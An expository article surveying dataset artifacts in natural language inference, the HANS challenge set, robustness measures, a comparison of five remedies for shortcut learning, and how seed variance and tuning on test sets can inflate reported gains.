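# Remedies for dataset artifacts in NLP: debiasing, bottlenecks, adapters, subsampling and model size compared

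## Dataset artifacts and how reliance on them is tested

A dataset artifact is a pattern in a dataset that predicts the correct label because of how people made the data, not because of the task the data should teach. A natural language processing (NLP) model trained on labelled examples can score well by relying on an artifact. It has then learned a shortcut, a decision rule that works on data like the training data and fails elsewhere. An artifact in the data does not guarantee a shortcut in the model, but the literature often uses the terms dataset bias, annotation artifacts and spurious correlations without separating the two. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) collects several of the competing definitions.

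Researchers have proposed at least five kinds of remedy. Explicit debiasing trains a model against a known shortcut. A bottleneck limits the information that a model can use. Adapters are small trainable modules inside a model whose original parameters stay fixed. Subsampling trains a model on a chosen subset of the data. Finally, some researchers argue that using a larger model removes most of the reliance on artifacts without special treatment. Many of the experiments date from 2019 to 2022, and a large share use a single task.

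### Natural language inference

In natural language inference (NLI), a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), cannot be true if the premise is (contradiction), or might or might not be true (neutral). For example, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors," contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch," and is neutral with respect to "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."

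Two datasets dominate work on artifacts. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford corpus, SNLI, with about 570,000 sentence pairs. Crowdworkers read an image caption and wrote three new ones, one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) repeated the procedure on ten genres of English, from telephone transcripts to travel guides. Their corpus, MNLI, has 392,702 training pairs and is the usual training set in this work. The training data covers five of the genres. Test items from those five form the "matched" section, and items from the other five form the "mismatched" section.

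The labels in MNLI are fairly reliable. Four more workers relabelled every test and development pair, and an individual worker's label agreed with the majority label 88.7% of the time. The artifacts come from how the original workers wrote the hypotheses.

### What the writing process leaves behind

Someone who has to write three hypotheses for each of many premises will fall into habits. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) infers several of these habits from word statistics. A quick way to contradict a premise is to negate something, and "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" are strong signs of contradiction. Another is to write that somebody is sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity in a photograph. Neutral hypotheses tend to add a reason or an adjective, which makes them longer.

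To write an entailed hypothesis, workers often made the premise vaguer (a dog becomes an animal) or deleted words from it. In SNLI, the premise contains every word of the hypothesis in 8.8% of the entailed pairs, against 0.2% of the neutral and contradictory ones. High word overlap therefore predicts entailment. The instructions may be partly responsible, since the example with the two dogs comes from SNLI's guidelines, and "animal" and "outdoors" are among the words most typical of its entailed hypotheses.

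Researchers can measure how much such clues reveal by training a classifier on the hypotheses alone and comparing its accuracy with that of always choosing the most frequent label. Without such clues, the classifier should do no better, because nobody can tell whether one sentence follows from another without seeing both. Gururangan and colleagues trained a classifier that uses only words and word pairs. It reached 67.0% on SNLI, where the most frequent label gives 34.3%. On MNLI it reached 53.9% on the matched section and 52.3% on the mismatched one, against about 35%. The two MNLI figures are close, so a change of genre barely weakens the clues, presumably because the same procedure produced both sections.

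Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test with a neural network on ten datasets. The hypothesis-only model scored 69.0% on SNLI and 55.5% on the matched MNLI development set. It clearly beat always guessing the most frequent label on six of the ten datasets and did no better on the other four. The largest gains came where people had written the hypotheses, but artifacts can also come from sources other than crowdworkers. On one dataset converted automatically from linguistic annotations, the hypothesis-only model scored 86.6%, above the best published result for models that saw both sentences (80.6%).

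Newer datasets are often generated by language models, and their artifacts seem to be worse. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave the SNLI instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B and had them write hypotheses for a third of the SNLI training premises. A hypothesis-only classifier built on BERT, a pretrained language model, reached between 86% and 96% accuracy on the generated hypotheses, compared with 72% on the human-written originals. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in GPT-4's share of about 134,000 training pairs. Proebsting and Poliak deliberately left the output unfiltered, unlike most people who build datasets this way, and the generators date from 2023. Even with these limits, the results show that replacing crowdworkers with language models does not by itself remove artifacts.

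### From artifacts in the data to shortcuts in the model

Most of the models in this literature are pretrained encoders. An encoder turns a text into a series of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word, and each vector depends on the whole text. BERT, which Google released in 2018, learned to do this by filling in masked words in a very large body of unlabelled text and by judging whether one passage followed another. RoBERTa, which Facebook released a year later, has the same architecture but was trained longer and on more text. Both come in two common sizes, base and large. *Generalization in NLI* (Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers, 2021) gives 110 million parameters for BERT-base, 340 million for BERT-large, and slightly more for each RoBERTa counterpart.

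To apply such a pretrained model to NLI, researchers add a small classifier with three outputs, feed the model the premise and hypothesis together, and continue training on MNLI. This is called full fine-tuning if training can change every parameter of the pretrained model, and it is the baseline for comparing the remedies. The result also depends on the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, so two runs on the same data with different seeds can produce rather different models.

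Gururangan and colleagues tested whether models that see both sentences use the clues that a hypothesis-only classifier can find. They split each test set into Easy items, which their classifier got right, and Hard items, which it got wrong. The best of three strong models of the time scored 93.4% on the Easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the Hard part, and 87.6% and 64.1% on the same parts of matched MNLI. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The large drop seems to support a weaker conclusion, because Hard items may be hard for other reasons, and a model that predicted from the hypothesis exactly as the classifier did would have got none of them right.

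Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, directly tested whether NLI models ignore the premise. They picked items whose label a simple model could guess, mostly from the hypothesis alone, and rewrote the premise by hand to change the correct label without changing the hypothesis. In one item, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. She is in a green field in the original premise and on the ox in the Sahara in the edited one. A model that ignored the premise would keep its old answer and be wrong every time.

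A fully fine-tuned RoBERTa-base mostly changed its answer on the edited items. On the SNLI half of the 600 items, its accuracy was between 76% and 90% for five of the six possible label changes. It was only 42% for the change from neutral to entailment, which conflicts with the paper's summary that accuracy was consistently above 70%. Even so, the results support the main point that a strong hypothesis-only baseline is a warning that models could ignore the premise, but doesn't prove that they do. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), a follow-up with more tasks and datasets, reported less reassuring results, with reliance on partial input depending on the task and the data.

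Testing whether a model relies on a shortcut requires items on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. A test set built for this purpose is called a challenge set.

### HANS

The best-known challenge set for NLI is HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. It targets three shortcuts that exploit the overlap between premise and hypothesis. They called these shortcuts heuristics, and the term is still used.

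| Heuristic | The premise entails... | Pair where the rule is right | Pair where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any hypothesis made of its words | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
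| Constituent | any complete phrase in its parse tree | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. → The actor slept. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

The three heuristics are nested, because every complete phrase in the premise is an unbroken run of words, and every such run overlaps fully with the premise. To separate them, McCoy and colleagues made sure that no example for a broader heuristic also fit a narrower one. They wrote ten sentence templates per heuristic, five where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template, 30,000 in all. They also chose nouns that would be plausible in either order. A doctor can visit a lawyer as easily as a lawyer can visit a doctor, so world knowledge doesn't help a model choose the label.

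MNLI has three labels, but HANS has only two, entailment and non-entailment, because contradiction and neutral are hard to tell apart on HANS items. For example, if the judge helped the actor, the actor may also have helped the judge, which suggests neutral, but the sentence weakly implies that he did not. To score an MNLI model on HANS, one takes its highest-scoring label and counts both contradiction and neutral as non-entailment. Adding the contradiction and neutral scores together first made little difference in practice.

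This fixes the meaning of a HANS score. Half of the pairs, 15,000, are entailments, and on exactly these the heuristics are right. A model that answers "entailment" every time gets all of that half and none of the other:

(15,000 + 0) / 30,000 = 50%

A model that guesses at random among the three MNLI labels also scores 50% overall. It predicts "entailment" a third of the time, so it gets 33% of the entailed half right and 67% of the other half. An overall score near 50% could therefore come from either complete reliance on overlap or random guessing, and the two halves have to be scored separately to tell which.

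McCoy and colleagues did so for four models trained on MNLI, including BERT-base. All four were almost always right on the entailed half, but their accuracy on the other half was below 10% in most categories. BERT, which scored 84% on MNLI, did best of the four on the lexical overlap items, but it scored 0% on pairs that only swap subject and object, such as the example above with the doctors and the lawyer.

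Difficulty alone would not make a model fail on only one half of HANS, because crowdworkers found the two halves about equally hard. On a sample of the dataset, they scored 75% on one half and 77% on the other. Their overall accuracy was 76%, well below the 92% that people from the same pool achieve on MNLI, while three linguists averaged 97% on HANS.

HANS is still in use. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) used it to test a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, merging the labels in the same way. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that a BERT-base model with ordinary fine-tuning scored 84.6% on MNLI and 52.4% on HANS. On the non-entailed lexical overlap items, it scored 9.5%, with a stated spread of 9.8 points.

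### Why training on MNLI teaches the shortcut

Models learn the overlap rule partly because few training examples contradict it. McCoy and colleagues searched the MNLI training set for pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. The label is entailment, as the overlap rule predicts, in 2,158 of these pairs and something else in the other 261. Training examples like these 261, whose label contradicts the shortcut, are called counterexamples, or minority examples in many papers. They make up less than 0.07% of the training data, so a model can get all of them wrong with almost no penalty in training.

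Even 261 overstates the number of examples that push a model to give up the shortcut. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks ("I don't care" against "I care"). A model can fit these and keep the first shortcut by learning a second, that a negation in the premise alone means contradiction. The remaining counterexamples are few, though Tu and colleagues (2020) traced improvement on HANS to such counterexamples.

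Training on more counterexamples changes the outcome, which suggests that BERT's architecture is not the obstacle. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs in the style of HANS to the training data, about 8% of MNLI's size, BERT did very well on HANS and lost no accuracy on MNLI (84.4%, from 84.1%). Some of the improvement on HANS surely came from learning the templates. To check, they withheld certain sentence types from the added pairs and tested BERT on those. It did well on some of the withheld types and failed on others. After seeing passive premises only in non-entailed pairs, it scored 0% on passives that do entail their hypothesis. It had apparently replaced one shortcut with another, which a high HANS score does not rule out.

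### Three measures

Studies of the remedies report their results in three different currencies, and a good deal of apparent disagreement comes from mixing them.

The simplest measure of reliance on artifacts is out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, the share of correct answers on test data from a different source than the training data. Accuracy on data from the same source is called in-distribution accuracy. The OOD data may be a challenge set like HANS or an independently collected dataset for the same task, and researchers dispute how far a result on one such set generalizes to others. Data from a new source is a poor test if it contains the same artifacts as the training data. For example, the strongest model that Williams and colleagues trained on MNLI scored 72.3% on the matched section and 72.1% on the mismatched section, which has new genres but the same artifacts.

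The second measure, the heuristic gap, isolates reliance on one particular shortcut. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, define it on a challenge set as

heuristic gap = accuracy where the shortcut is right − accuracy where it is wrong

The gap is 100 points for a model that always follows the shortcut and 0 for one whose accuracy does not depend on it. Their results for BERT-base show that the gap can shrink greatly while ordinary test accuracy barely changes. After one pass through MNLI, the model scored 97.3% on the lexical overlap items of HANS where the rule is right and 3.6% where it is wrong, a gap of 93.7 points. After six passes, it scored 62.0% and 43.5%, a gap of 18.5 points. Over the same training, accuracy on the MNLI development set rose from 83.8% to 84.5%.

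The gap shrank by four fifths, but a small gap is a good result only when accuracy is also high. Averaged over the two halves, accuracy on these items rose only from about 50% to about 53%. The longer-trained model had largely stopped following the overlap rule without learning a better one.

Effective robustness, the third measure, comes from image recognition. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, start from a pair of imaginary models. One scores 80% in-distribution and 75% out-of-distribution, the other 90% and 76%. The second wins on OOD accuracy, yet it loses 14 points under the shift where the first loses 5. Its small lead may owe everything to its being better at the task in general. To remove this confounder, they plot many ordinary models, in-distribution accuracy on one axis and OOD accuracy on the other,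 and fit a trend β that gives the OOD accuracy one would expect at each level of in-distribution accuracy. The effective robustness of a model f is whatever it achieves beyond that:

ρ(f) = OOD accuracy of f − β(in-distribution accuracy of f)

An ordinary model lies on the trend and has ρ near 0. In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) extended the method to NLP. They evaluated more than 350 models and fitted the trend to the fully fine-tuned ones.

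An invented example shows how the measures can disagree. Suppose ordinary models score 20 points lower out-of-distribution (OOD) than in-distribution, whatever their in-distribution score, and the OOD set is a challenge set split into two halves. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Invented model | In-distribution accuracy | Shortcut right | Shortcut wrong | OOD accuracy | Heuristic gap | Trend predicts | Effective robustness |
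|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, ordinary | 80 | 85 | 35 | 60 | 50 | 60 | 0 |
| Large, ordinary | 88 | 91 | 45 | 68 | 46 | 68 | 0 |
| Small, debiased | 78 | 70 | 58 | 64 | 12 | 58 | +6 |
| Small, debiased too hard | 66 | 58 | 54 | 56 | 4 | 46 | +10 |

Going from the small to the large ordinary model raises OOD accuracy by 8 points but leaves effective robustness unchanged. Someone choosing between the two for use outside the training distribution should therefore prefer the larger one, even though its size does nothing for robustness beyond making the model better in general.

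The bottom row shows that the gap and effective robustness can mislead. That model has the smallest gap and the highest effective robustness in the table, but the lowest accuracy on both in-distribution and OOD data. Taori and colleagues anticipated such cases and proposed a companion measure, relative robustness, which is the change in OOD accuracy that a treatment causes in a given model. Here it is −4, compared with the untreated small model. They hold that a useful treatment should raise both effective and relative robustness.

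Effective robustness is also less reliable when the OOD set is a challenge set, because it depends on a consistent trend. Taori and colleagues found that the trend fit some naturally collected image sets very closely. But it bent sharply for a set of photographs that other researchers had selected because a particular model failed on them. Models weaker than that one stayed near chance, while stronger models improved steeply. HANS is prone to the same problem. A model that follows the overlap rule stays at 50% however good it becomes at MNLI, so a line fitted through such models predicts very little about models that have stopped following the rule. Accuracy on each of the two halves of HANS is a safer measure.

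## One study that compared five remedies

In 2021, Bhargava and colleagues tried all five kinds of remedy in a single study, training every model on MNLI and testing it on HANS. Most work on artifacts proposes one method and compares it with its own baseline, so a common test is useful even when the results disappoint. The study appeared at a workshop for negative results in NLP, and its abstract reports two successful strategies and three unsuccessful ones.

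That count is hard to use because the five results are not equally informative. Some of the models never learned MNLI properly, so their HANS scores are almost meaningless. Other results come from a single training run. The comparison of model sizes also varies something besides size.

### What the study tried

The study used Siamese encoders as a bottleneck. Ordinary BERT can match words across the premise and the hypothesis, but a Siamese model runs the same encoder on each sentence separately and passes only the two outputs to its classifier. This prevents word-by-word comparison, which might make it harder for the model to rely on word overlap.

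For explicit debiasing, the researchers used HEX, which removes from a model's output whatever a simpler model that ignores word order could have contributed. They also trained adapters instead of the whole model.

They chose subsets of the training data in two ways. One used a data map, which sorts examples by how confidently and consistently a model learns their labels. The other used K-means, a standard algorithm for grouping similar items.

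Finally, they fully fine-tuned models of many sizes, from BERT-tiny, which has only two layers, to RoBERTa-large. They used two training programs, or trainers, whose results did not always agree.

### Two methods that did not learn the task

HEX scored 56.25% on MNLI and 50.58% on HANS. The HANS score looks like a failure to remove the overlap shortcut, but HEX seems to have had a more basic problem. On MNLI, it had access to both sentences and still scored less than one point above the 55.5% that Poliak and colleagues had reached without the premise.

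Bhargava and colleagues tried 14 values of λ, the method's weighting parameter. Accuracy stayed between 47% and 58% on MNLI and was always near 50% on HANS, so an unlucky choice of λ is unlikely to explain the result.

Most of the Siamese models had the same problem. Those with a frozen encoder, whose pretrained parameters stayed fixed during training, scored between 51% and 61% on MNLI. The lowest of these scores is below that of a hypothesis-only classifier.

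The low scores of the frozen encoders probably have more to do with freezing them than with the Siamese design, which encodes the two sentences separately. Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *Towards Robustifying NLI Models Against Lexical Dataset Biases*, also encoded the sentences separately. Their encoder was a BiLSTM, a type of network that predates BERT and reads a sentence word by word in both directions, and it reached 69.8% on MNLI.

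| Model | What it can use | MNLI accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent label | Neither sentence | 35.4 |
| Word-based classifier (Gururangan and colleagues) | Hypothesis only | 53.9 |
| Neural classifier (Poliak and colleagues) | Hypothesis only | 55.5 |
| HEX, reported result (Bhargava and colleagues) | Both sentences | 56.25 |
| HEX, 14 values of λ (Bhargava and colleagues) | Both sentences | 47–58 |
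| Siamese, frozen encoders (Bhargava and colleagues) | Both, read separately | 51–61 |
| BiLSTM without debiasing (Zhou and Bansal) | Both, read separately | 69.8 |
| BERT-base, full fine-tuning (*UNMASK*) | Both, read together | 84.6 |

If a model has not learned the task and its answers are unrelated to whether the premise entails the hypothesis, it will score about 50% on HANS however often it answers "entailment". A score of 50.58% therefore does not show that HEX left the overlap shortcut in place.

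Scoring the two halves of HANS separately helps, but less so when the model is weak. Bhargava and colleagues also corrupted characters in the text and found that uncertain models drifted towards answering "entailment". On HANS, this drift would look like the overlap shortcut, with high accuracy on the entailed half and low accuracy on the other. A large gap between the two scores is therefore much better evidence of a shortcut in a model that does well on MNLI than in a weak model that may only be uncertain.

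### HEX can work elsewhere

The HEX result also doesn't settle whether the method works in general. Bhargava and colleagues followed the set-up of Zhou and Bansal, who had applied HEX successfully to their BiLSTM. HEX lowered that model's MNLI score by only 1.4 points, from 69.8% to 68.4%, averaged over five runs.

The study measured reliance on word overlap with 1,100 MNLI pairs that had very high overlap, half of them entailed. HEX raised accuracy on the non-entailed half from 59.4% to 69.3%, while accuracy on the whole set fell slightly, from 76.3% to 75.1%. Because the halves are equal in size, accuracy on the entailed half must have fallen from 93.2% to 80.9%. The heuristic gap between the two halves therefore shrank from 33.8 points to 11.6.

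The same figures are evidence against the idea behind the Siamese models. The BiLSTM already processed the two sentences separately, yet it had a gap of 33.8 points before debiasing. Keeping the sentences apart until the end evidently does not stop a model from using their overlap.

Zhou and Bansal did not try HEX on models like BERT. They expected difficulties because such models do most of their inference by comparing words across the two sentences, and do not build one vector that HEX could act on. Even with the BiLSTM, they had to start from a trained model and keep its bottom layer fixed to make training stable. The failure in 2021 somewhat supports their caution, but it doesn't show whether HEX is unsuited to BERT-based models or this attempt went wrong in training.

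More recently, *UNMASK* (2026) pointed to a similar difficulty with LEACE, a different projection method that erases chosen features from a model's internal representation. With LEACE, BERT-base lost about 15 points on MNLI, and its accuracy on SNLI fell from 80.1% to 62.6%. RoBERTa-base lost only two points on SNLI.

Other ways of debiasing BERT work without this damage. The best method for HANS in *UNMASK* reweights the training examples and trains the main model together with a bias-only model, a limited model that predicts labels from the shortcut alone. It raised BERT-base from 52.4% to 65.0% on HANS and lowered its MNLI score by at most 1.2 points. The standard deviation over three seeds was 4.4 points, so the exact gain is uncertain, but a gain this large is hard to reconcile with the view that explicit debiasing does not work on BERT. The 2021 study tested only one debiasing method,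 which was apparently a poor choice.

### Adapters and chosen subsets

A simpler weakness of the adapter results is that each comes from one run. HANS scores can vary a great deal between seeds even when nothing else changes, as they did for BERT-base in *UNMASK*, so a difference of a few points in either direction is weak evidence about adapters in general.

The K-means subsets did not improve generalization to HANS. This is not very surprising, because MNLI contains few examples whose label contradicts the shortcut. McCoy and colleagues found 261, and a random tenth of the training data would include only about 26 of them. Grouping examples by similarity would not necessarily include many more, because it does not select for them.

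A data map has a better chance in principle, because counterexamples should be among the examples that a model learns slowly, and a data map can identify those. But a model may also learn an example slowly because it is ambiguous or mislabeled, so selecting the slowly learned examples also brings in ambiguous and mislabeled ones.

Selection also cannot add examples that the dataset lacks. Zhou and Bansal repeated counterexamples in the training data instead of removing other examples. For word overlap, they took non-entailed pairs with the highest overlap and added up to 50,000 copies. BERT-base hardly changed. On the non-entailed half of their high-overlap set, where it had little room to improve, it scored 87.0% before and 87.5% after. Their other overlap test includes items that add the phrase "and true is true" to the hypothesis, which lowers the overlap without changing the label. On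 these items, which the bias gets wrong, BERT-base scored 6.5% before and 5.9% after.

Removing examples can create new artifacts. Gururangan and colleagues considered deleting every contradiction that contains the word "no". The remaining examples with "no" would then mostly be neutral or entailed, so a model could learn to treat "no" as a sign that an example is not a contradiction. They thought balancing such words across the labels would be better than filtering them out.

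### What the size comparison compares

Increasing model size appears to have been the most successful remedy, but the improvement was not steady. HANS accuracy stayed near 50% from BERT-tiny to BERT-medium, which has eight layers, and rose clearly above that only in larger models. These results give no reason to expect that doubling the size of a small model would improve its performance on HANS.

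The overall score does not establish a threshold below which size has no effect, because a model's behaviour on the two halves of HANS can change while the average stays the same. This is roughly what happened when Bandel and colleagues trained BERT-base for longer. The small BERT models may all have relied on overlap to the same degree, or they may have differed in ways that the average does not show.

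A more serious problem is that the models at the top of the range differ in more than size. RoBERTa-base is barely larger than BERT-base, but it had more pretraining. When *UNMASK* repeated ordinary fine-tuning with three seeds, BERT-base scored 52.4% on HANS and RoBERTa-base 74.5%. Both figures are close to what Bhargava and colleagues obtained with one of their two trainers. The 22-point difference must come mostly from pretraining, since the two models are so similar in size.

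A series that runs from BERT-tiny to RoBERTa-large therefore changes both model size and model family. Comparisons within one family isolate the effect of size better, and in these the larger model does not always win by much. ALBERT is a variant of BERT that reuses the same parameters in every layer. Under the second trainer, ALBERT-large barely beat ALBERT-base on HANS.

Better pretraining does not help against every shortcut. *UNMASK* also fine-tuned both base models to detect toxic online comments, a task where mentions of particular social groups can act as a shortcut. It divided the comments into 16 groups by label and identity mentioned, measured accuracy on each group, and reported the lowest. RoBERTa-base scored 55.7% and BERT-base 59.0%, although RoBERTa-base did better on HANS.

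Later tests of much larger models on HANS have had mixed results. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two families of open language models on 128 MNLI examples. In the OPT family, average HANS accuracy over three runs rose from 51.7% at 2.7 billion parameters to 59.3% at 30 billion. In the OLMo 2 family, it was 52.7% at 7 billion, 51.3% at 13 billion and 61.5% at 32 billion. The 13-billion model also did much worse on MNLI than the 7-billion model, so its low HANS score may be due more to poor fine-tuning than to its size.

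All of these averages are below that of RoBERTa-base, even though the largest of these models has over 200 times as many parameters. The comparison is not fair, because RoBERTa-base was trained on all of MNLI and the others on 128 examples. It still shows that a HANS score depends on the amount of task data and the training method as well as the model, and that size alone does not guarantee a high score.

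### A single challenge set

HANS was the study's only test outside MNLI, and Boglioni and colleagues list the study among several that rely on one OOD test set. This matters because a model can handle overlap well on some data and badly on HANS. Ordinary BERT-base got 87.0% of the non-entailed half right on the natural high-overlap pairs that Zhou and Bansal took from MNLI, and its heuristic gap was only 7 points. McCoy and colleagues had found that its accuracy on the non-entailed half of HANS was below 10% in most categories.

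Both results concern word overlap, and both are correct. The natural pairs come from the same source as the training data and may contain other clues to the correct label. HANS removes most of these clues and uses sentence types that are rare in MNLI. The same remedy could therefore look useless on one test and unnecessary on the other.

Doing well on one OOD set also doesn't guarantee doing well on another. After fine-tuning on 128 SNLI examples, the largest OPT model that Boglioni and colleagues tested averaged 86.0% on MNLI and 58.8% on HANS. On PAWS, whose sentence pairs share most of their words, it scored 49.7%, no better than chance.

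## How much of a reported gain could be chance or choice of test

Many of the gains debiasing papers report on HANS are between 2 and 10 points. Retraining the same model on the same data with a different seed or different training code can change the score by a similar amount.

### The same model trained 100 times

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times. The runs started from the same pretrained parameters and differed only in the starting values of the classifier on top and the order of the training examples. On the MNLI development set, every model scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of models gave the same label to 93.1% of the items on average.

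The models also agreed on the half of HANS where the heuristics are right, with scores of at least 93% for each heuristic. They differed on the other half, and mainly on lexical overlap:

| Items where the heuristic is wrong | Lowest (%) | Mean (%) | Highest (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 5 | 28 | 55 | 12 |
| Subsequence | 1 | 5 | 14 | 2 |
| Constituent | 3 | 13 | 24 | 4 |

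On pairs that only swap subject and object, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% across the trained models. Someone who trained only one could have concluded that BERT doesn't use word order in such pairs, or that it gets two thirds of them right.

The lexical overlap items in the table make up a sixth of HANS. A rise from 5% to 55% on them raises the overall HANS score by about 8 points, as much as many published remedies achieve. McCoy, Min and Linzen think training can end in many different solutions that fit MNLI equally well, so the seed determines which one a model reaches. They expect even more variation if pretraining were repeated too.

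### Why a test with 30,000 items is unstable

Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, trained several models with ten seeds each and found that scores varied more on HANS than on the MNLI development set, even though HANS has three times as many items and a larger test set should give more stable scores. For BERT-base, the standard deviation was 0.24 points on MNLI, 1.51 on HANS and 3.76 on a set of items that test numerical reasoning.

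The reason is that HANS items are not independent of each other. Let C_i be 1 if a model gets item i right and 0 if it gets it wrong. Over repeated training runs, the variance of accuracy on N items is

Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) Σ Var(C_i) + (2/N²) Σ_{i<j} Cov(C_i, C_j)

The variance terms measure how unpredictable each answer is on its own, and the covariance terms measure how far answers change together. Adding more items of the same kind shrinks the contribution of the variance terms but does not remove the effect of the covariance terms. On HANS, almost all of the instability comes from covariance. The variance terms alone would give a standard deviation of only 0.10 points.

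This fits how HANS was built. Each template produced 1,000 pairs, so a model that treats one template differently can change up to 1,000 answers. The figures from Zhou and colleagues imply that HANS is about as stable as a test with 130 unrelated items (30,000 × 0.10² / 1.51²). A standard error that treats the 30,000 answers as independent would be far too small.

### How large a difference has to be

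Suppose two methods are equally good, each has a standard deviation of σ between seeds, and a researcher averages n runs of each. In 95% of such comparisons, the difference between the averages will be within

±1.96 × σ × √(2/n)

For BERT-base, Bhargava and colleagues found a standard deviation of 4 points over 16 runs with one of their trainers. With σ = 4, the formula gives:

| Runs per method | 95% range for the difference (points) |
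|---|---|
| 1 | ±11.1 |
| 3 | ±6.4 |
| 5 | ±5.0 |
| 16 | ±2.8 |

The true ranges for three or five runs are somewhat wider, because so few runs give only a rough estimate of σ.

In *Mind the Trade-off* (2020), one debiasing method raised HANS accuracy from 61.1% to 64.9%, and two others gained about 7 points. At this noise level, none of these gains would be distinguishable from chance in single runs, and only the 7-point gains would be with five runs per method. The noise level depends on the set-up, so researchers should measure it in their own experiments. Zhou and colleagues measured 1.5 points, which gives a range of just ±1.9 points with five runs per method.

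A study also needs a good chance of detecting a real gain. With σ = 4, it would need about 18 runs per method to detect a true gain of 3.8 points four times out of five. The number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gain, so a gain half as large needs four times as many.

Larger models still have this problem. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model three times with the same settings. Accuracy varied more between seeds than it did with any change the paper had tested to the data or training recipe. The paper estimated that confirming its largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs per condition, and that confirming an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. Five conclusions that the researchers had already written down did not hold up. However, all three models reasoned in the intended language every time.

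Ordinary test sets can be noisy too, especially small ones. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a variance of 18.2 over five seeds on RTE, a small NLI dataset, or a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. When a model samples its answers at random, the score can vary even without retraining. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points over 20 evaluation runs, on mathematics tests so small that one question could be worth 3 points.

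### The baseline can move more than the remedy

More runs do not help if the baseline is poorly trained. Bhargava and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base with two trainers and got almost the same MNLI accuracy, 83.7% and 84%. On HANS, the averages were 54% and 69%, a gap far larger than variation between seeds can explain. They also found that published HANS scores for ordinary BERT-base ranged from 50.0% to 62.5%.

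This makes it risky to compare a new method with numbers copied from earlier papers. For example, *CausalAPM* (2023) reports 71.1% on HANS, averaged over five seeds, as the best result among ten debiasing methods. That is about 10 points above its own baseline but only 2 points above the untreated BERT-base of Bhargava and colleagues. The method may help in its own set-up, but the score alone is not evidence that it beats careful ordinary training.

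Rajič, Stresec and colleagues (2022), in *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics*, provide a case where improving the baseline removed almost the whole gain. Focal loss changes the training objective so that examples a model already gets confidently right count for less. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label, the loss is

−(1 − p)^γ × log(p)

With γ = 0, this is the ordinary loss, and higher values of γ give more weight to difficult examples. The researchers trained BERT-base on MNLI five times for each value. They first used early stopping, which keeps the version of the model with the lowest validation loss, here measured on the mismatched section of MNLI.

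| BERT-base | Ordinary loss, HANS (%) | Best focal loss, HANS (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With early stopping | 52.2 | 59.5 | 7.3 |
| Without early stopping | 64.8 | 65.2 | 0.5 |

Training without early stopping improved the ordinary model by 12.6 points, much more than focal loss did. Most of the apparent benefit of focal loss probably came from compensating for stopping training too soon.

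The stopping point matters more for some models than for others. Boglioni and colleagues found that the OOD scores of OPT models often went up and down during fine-tuning, while those of OLMo 2 models were fairly stable.

### Tuning on the challenge set

Most remedies have at least one setting to choose, such as γ in focal loss. If researchers try several values on HANS and report the best score, HANS is no longer an independent test of the method.

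Chance alone can produce a gain. Suppose a researcher trains one model with each of six values of a setting that has no effect. If the scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, the best of the six will score about 5 points above the true average and look like an improvement over a baseline trained only once.

Tuning on the test can also exploit real differences between versions of a model. Zhou and colleagues saved versions of BERT-base during training and chose one by its accuracy on either MNLI or 80% of HANS. On the remaining 20% of HANS, the models chosen on MNLI averaged 61.6% and those chosen on HANS averaged 64.3%, a gain of 2.7 points without any remedy. Both parts of HANS use the same templates, so the remaining 20% is not an independent test. Zhou and colleagues advise against treating such results as benchmark scores.

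Researchers have often been open about tuning on test sets. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, had no validation data with a suitable distribution shift, so they used the test sets to choose the strength of a penalty in one of their methods, and they called this an important caveat. They chose 0.03 for HANS and 2.0 for Adversarial SQuAD, a question-answering test with distracting sentences, so a value that suits one task may be useless for another.

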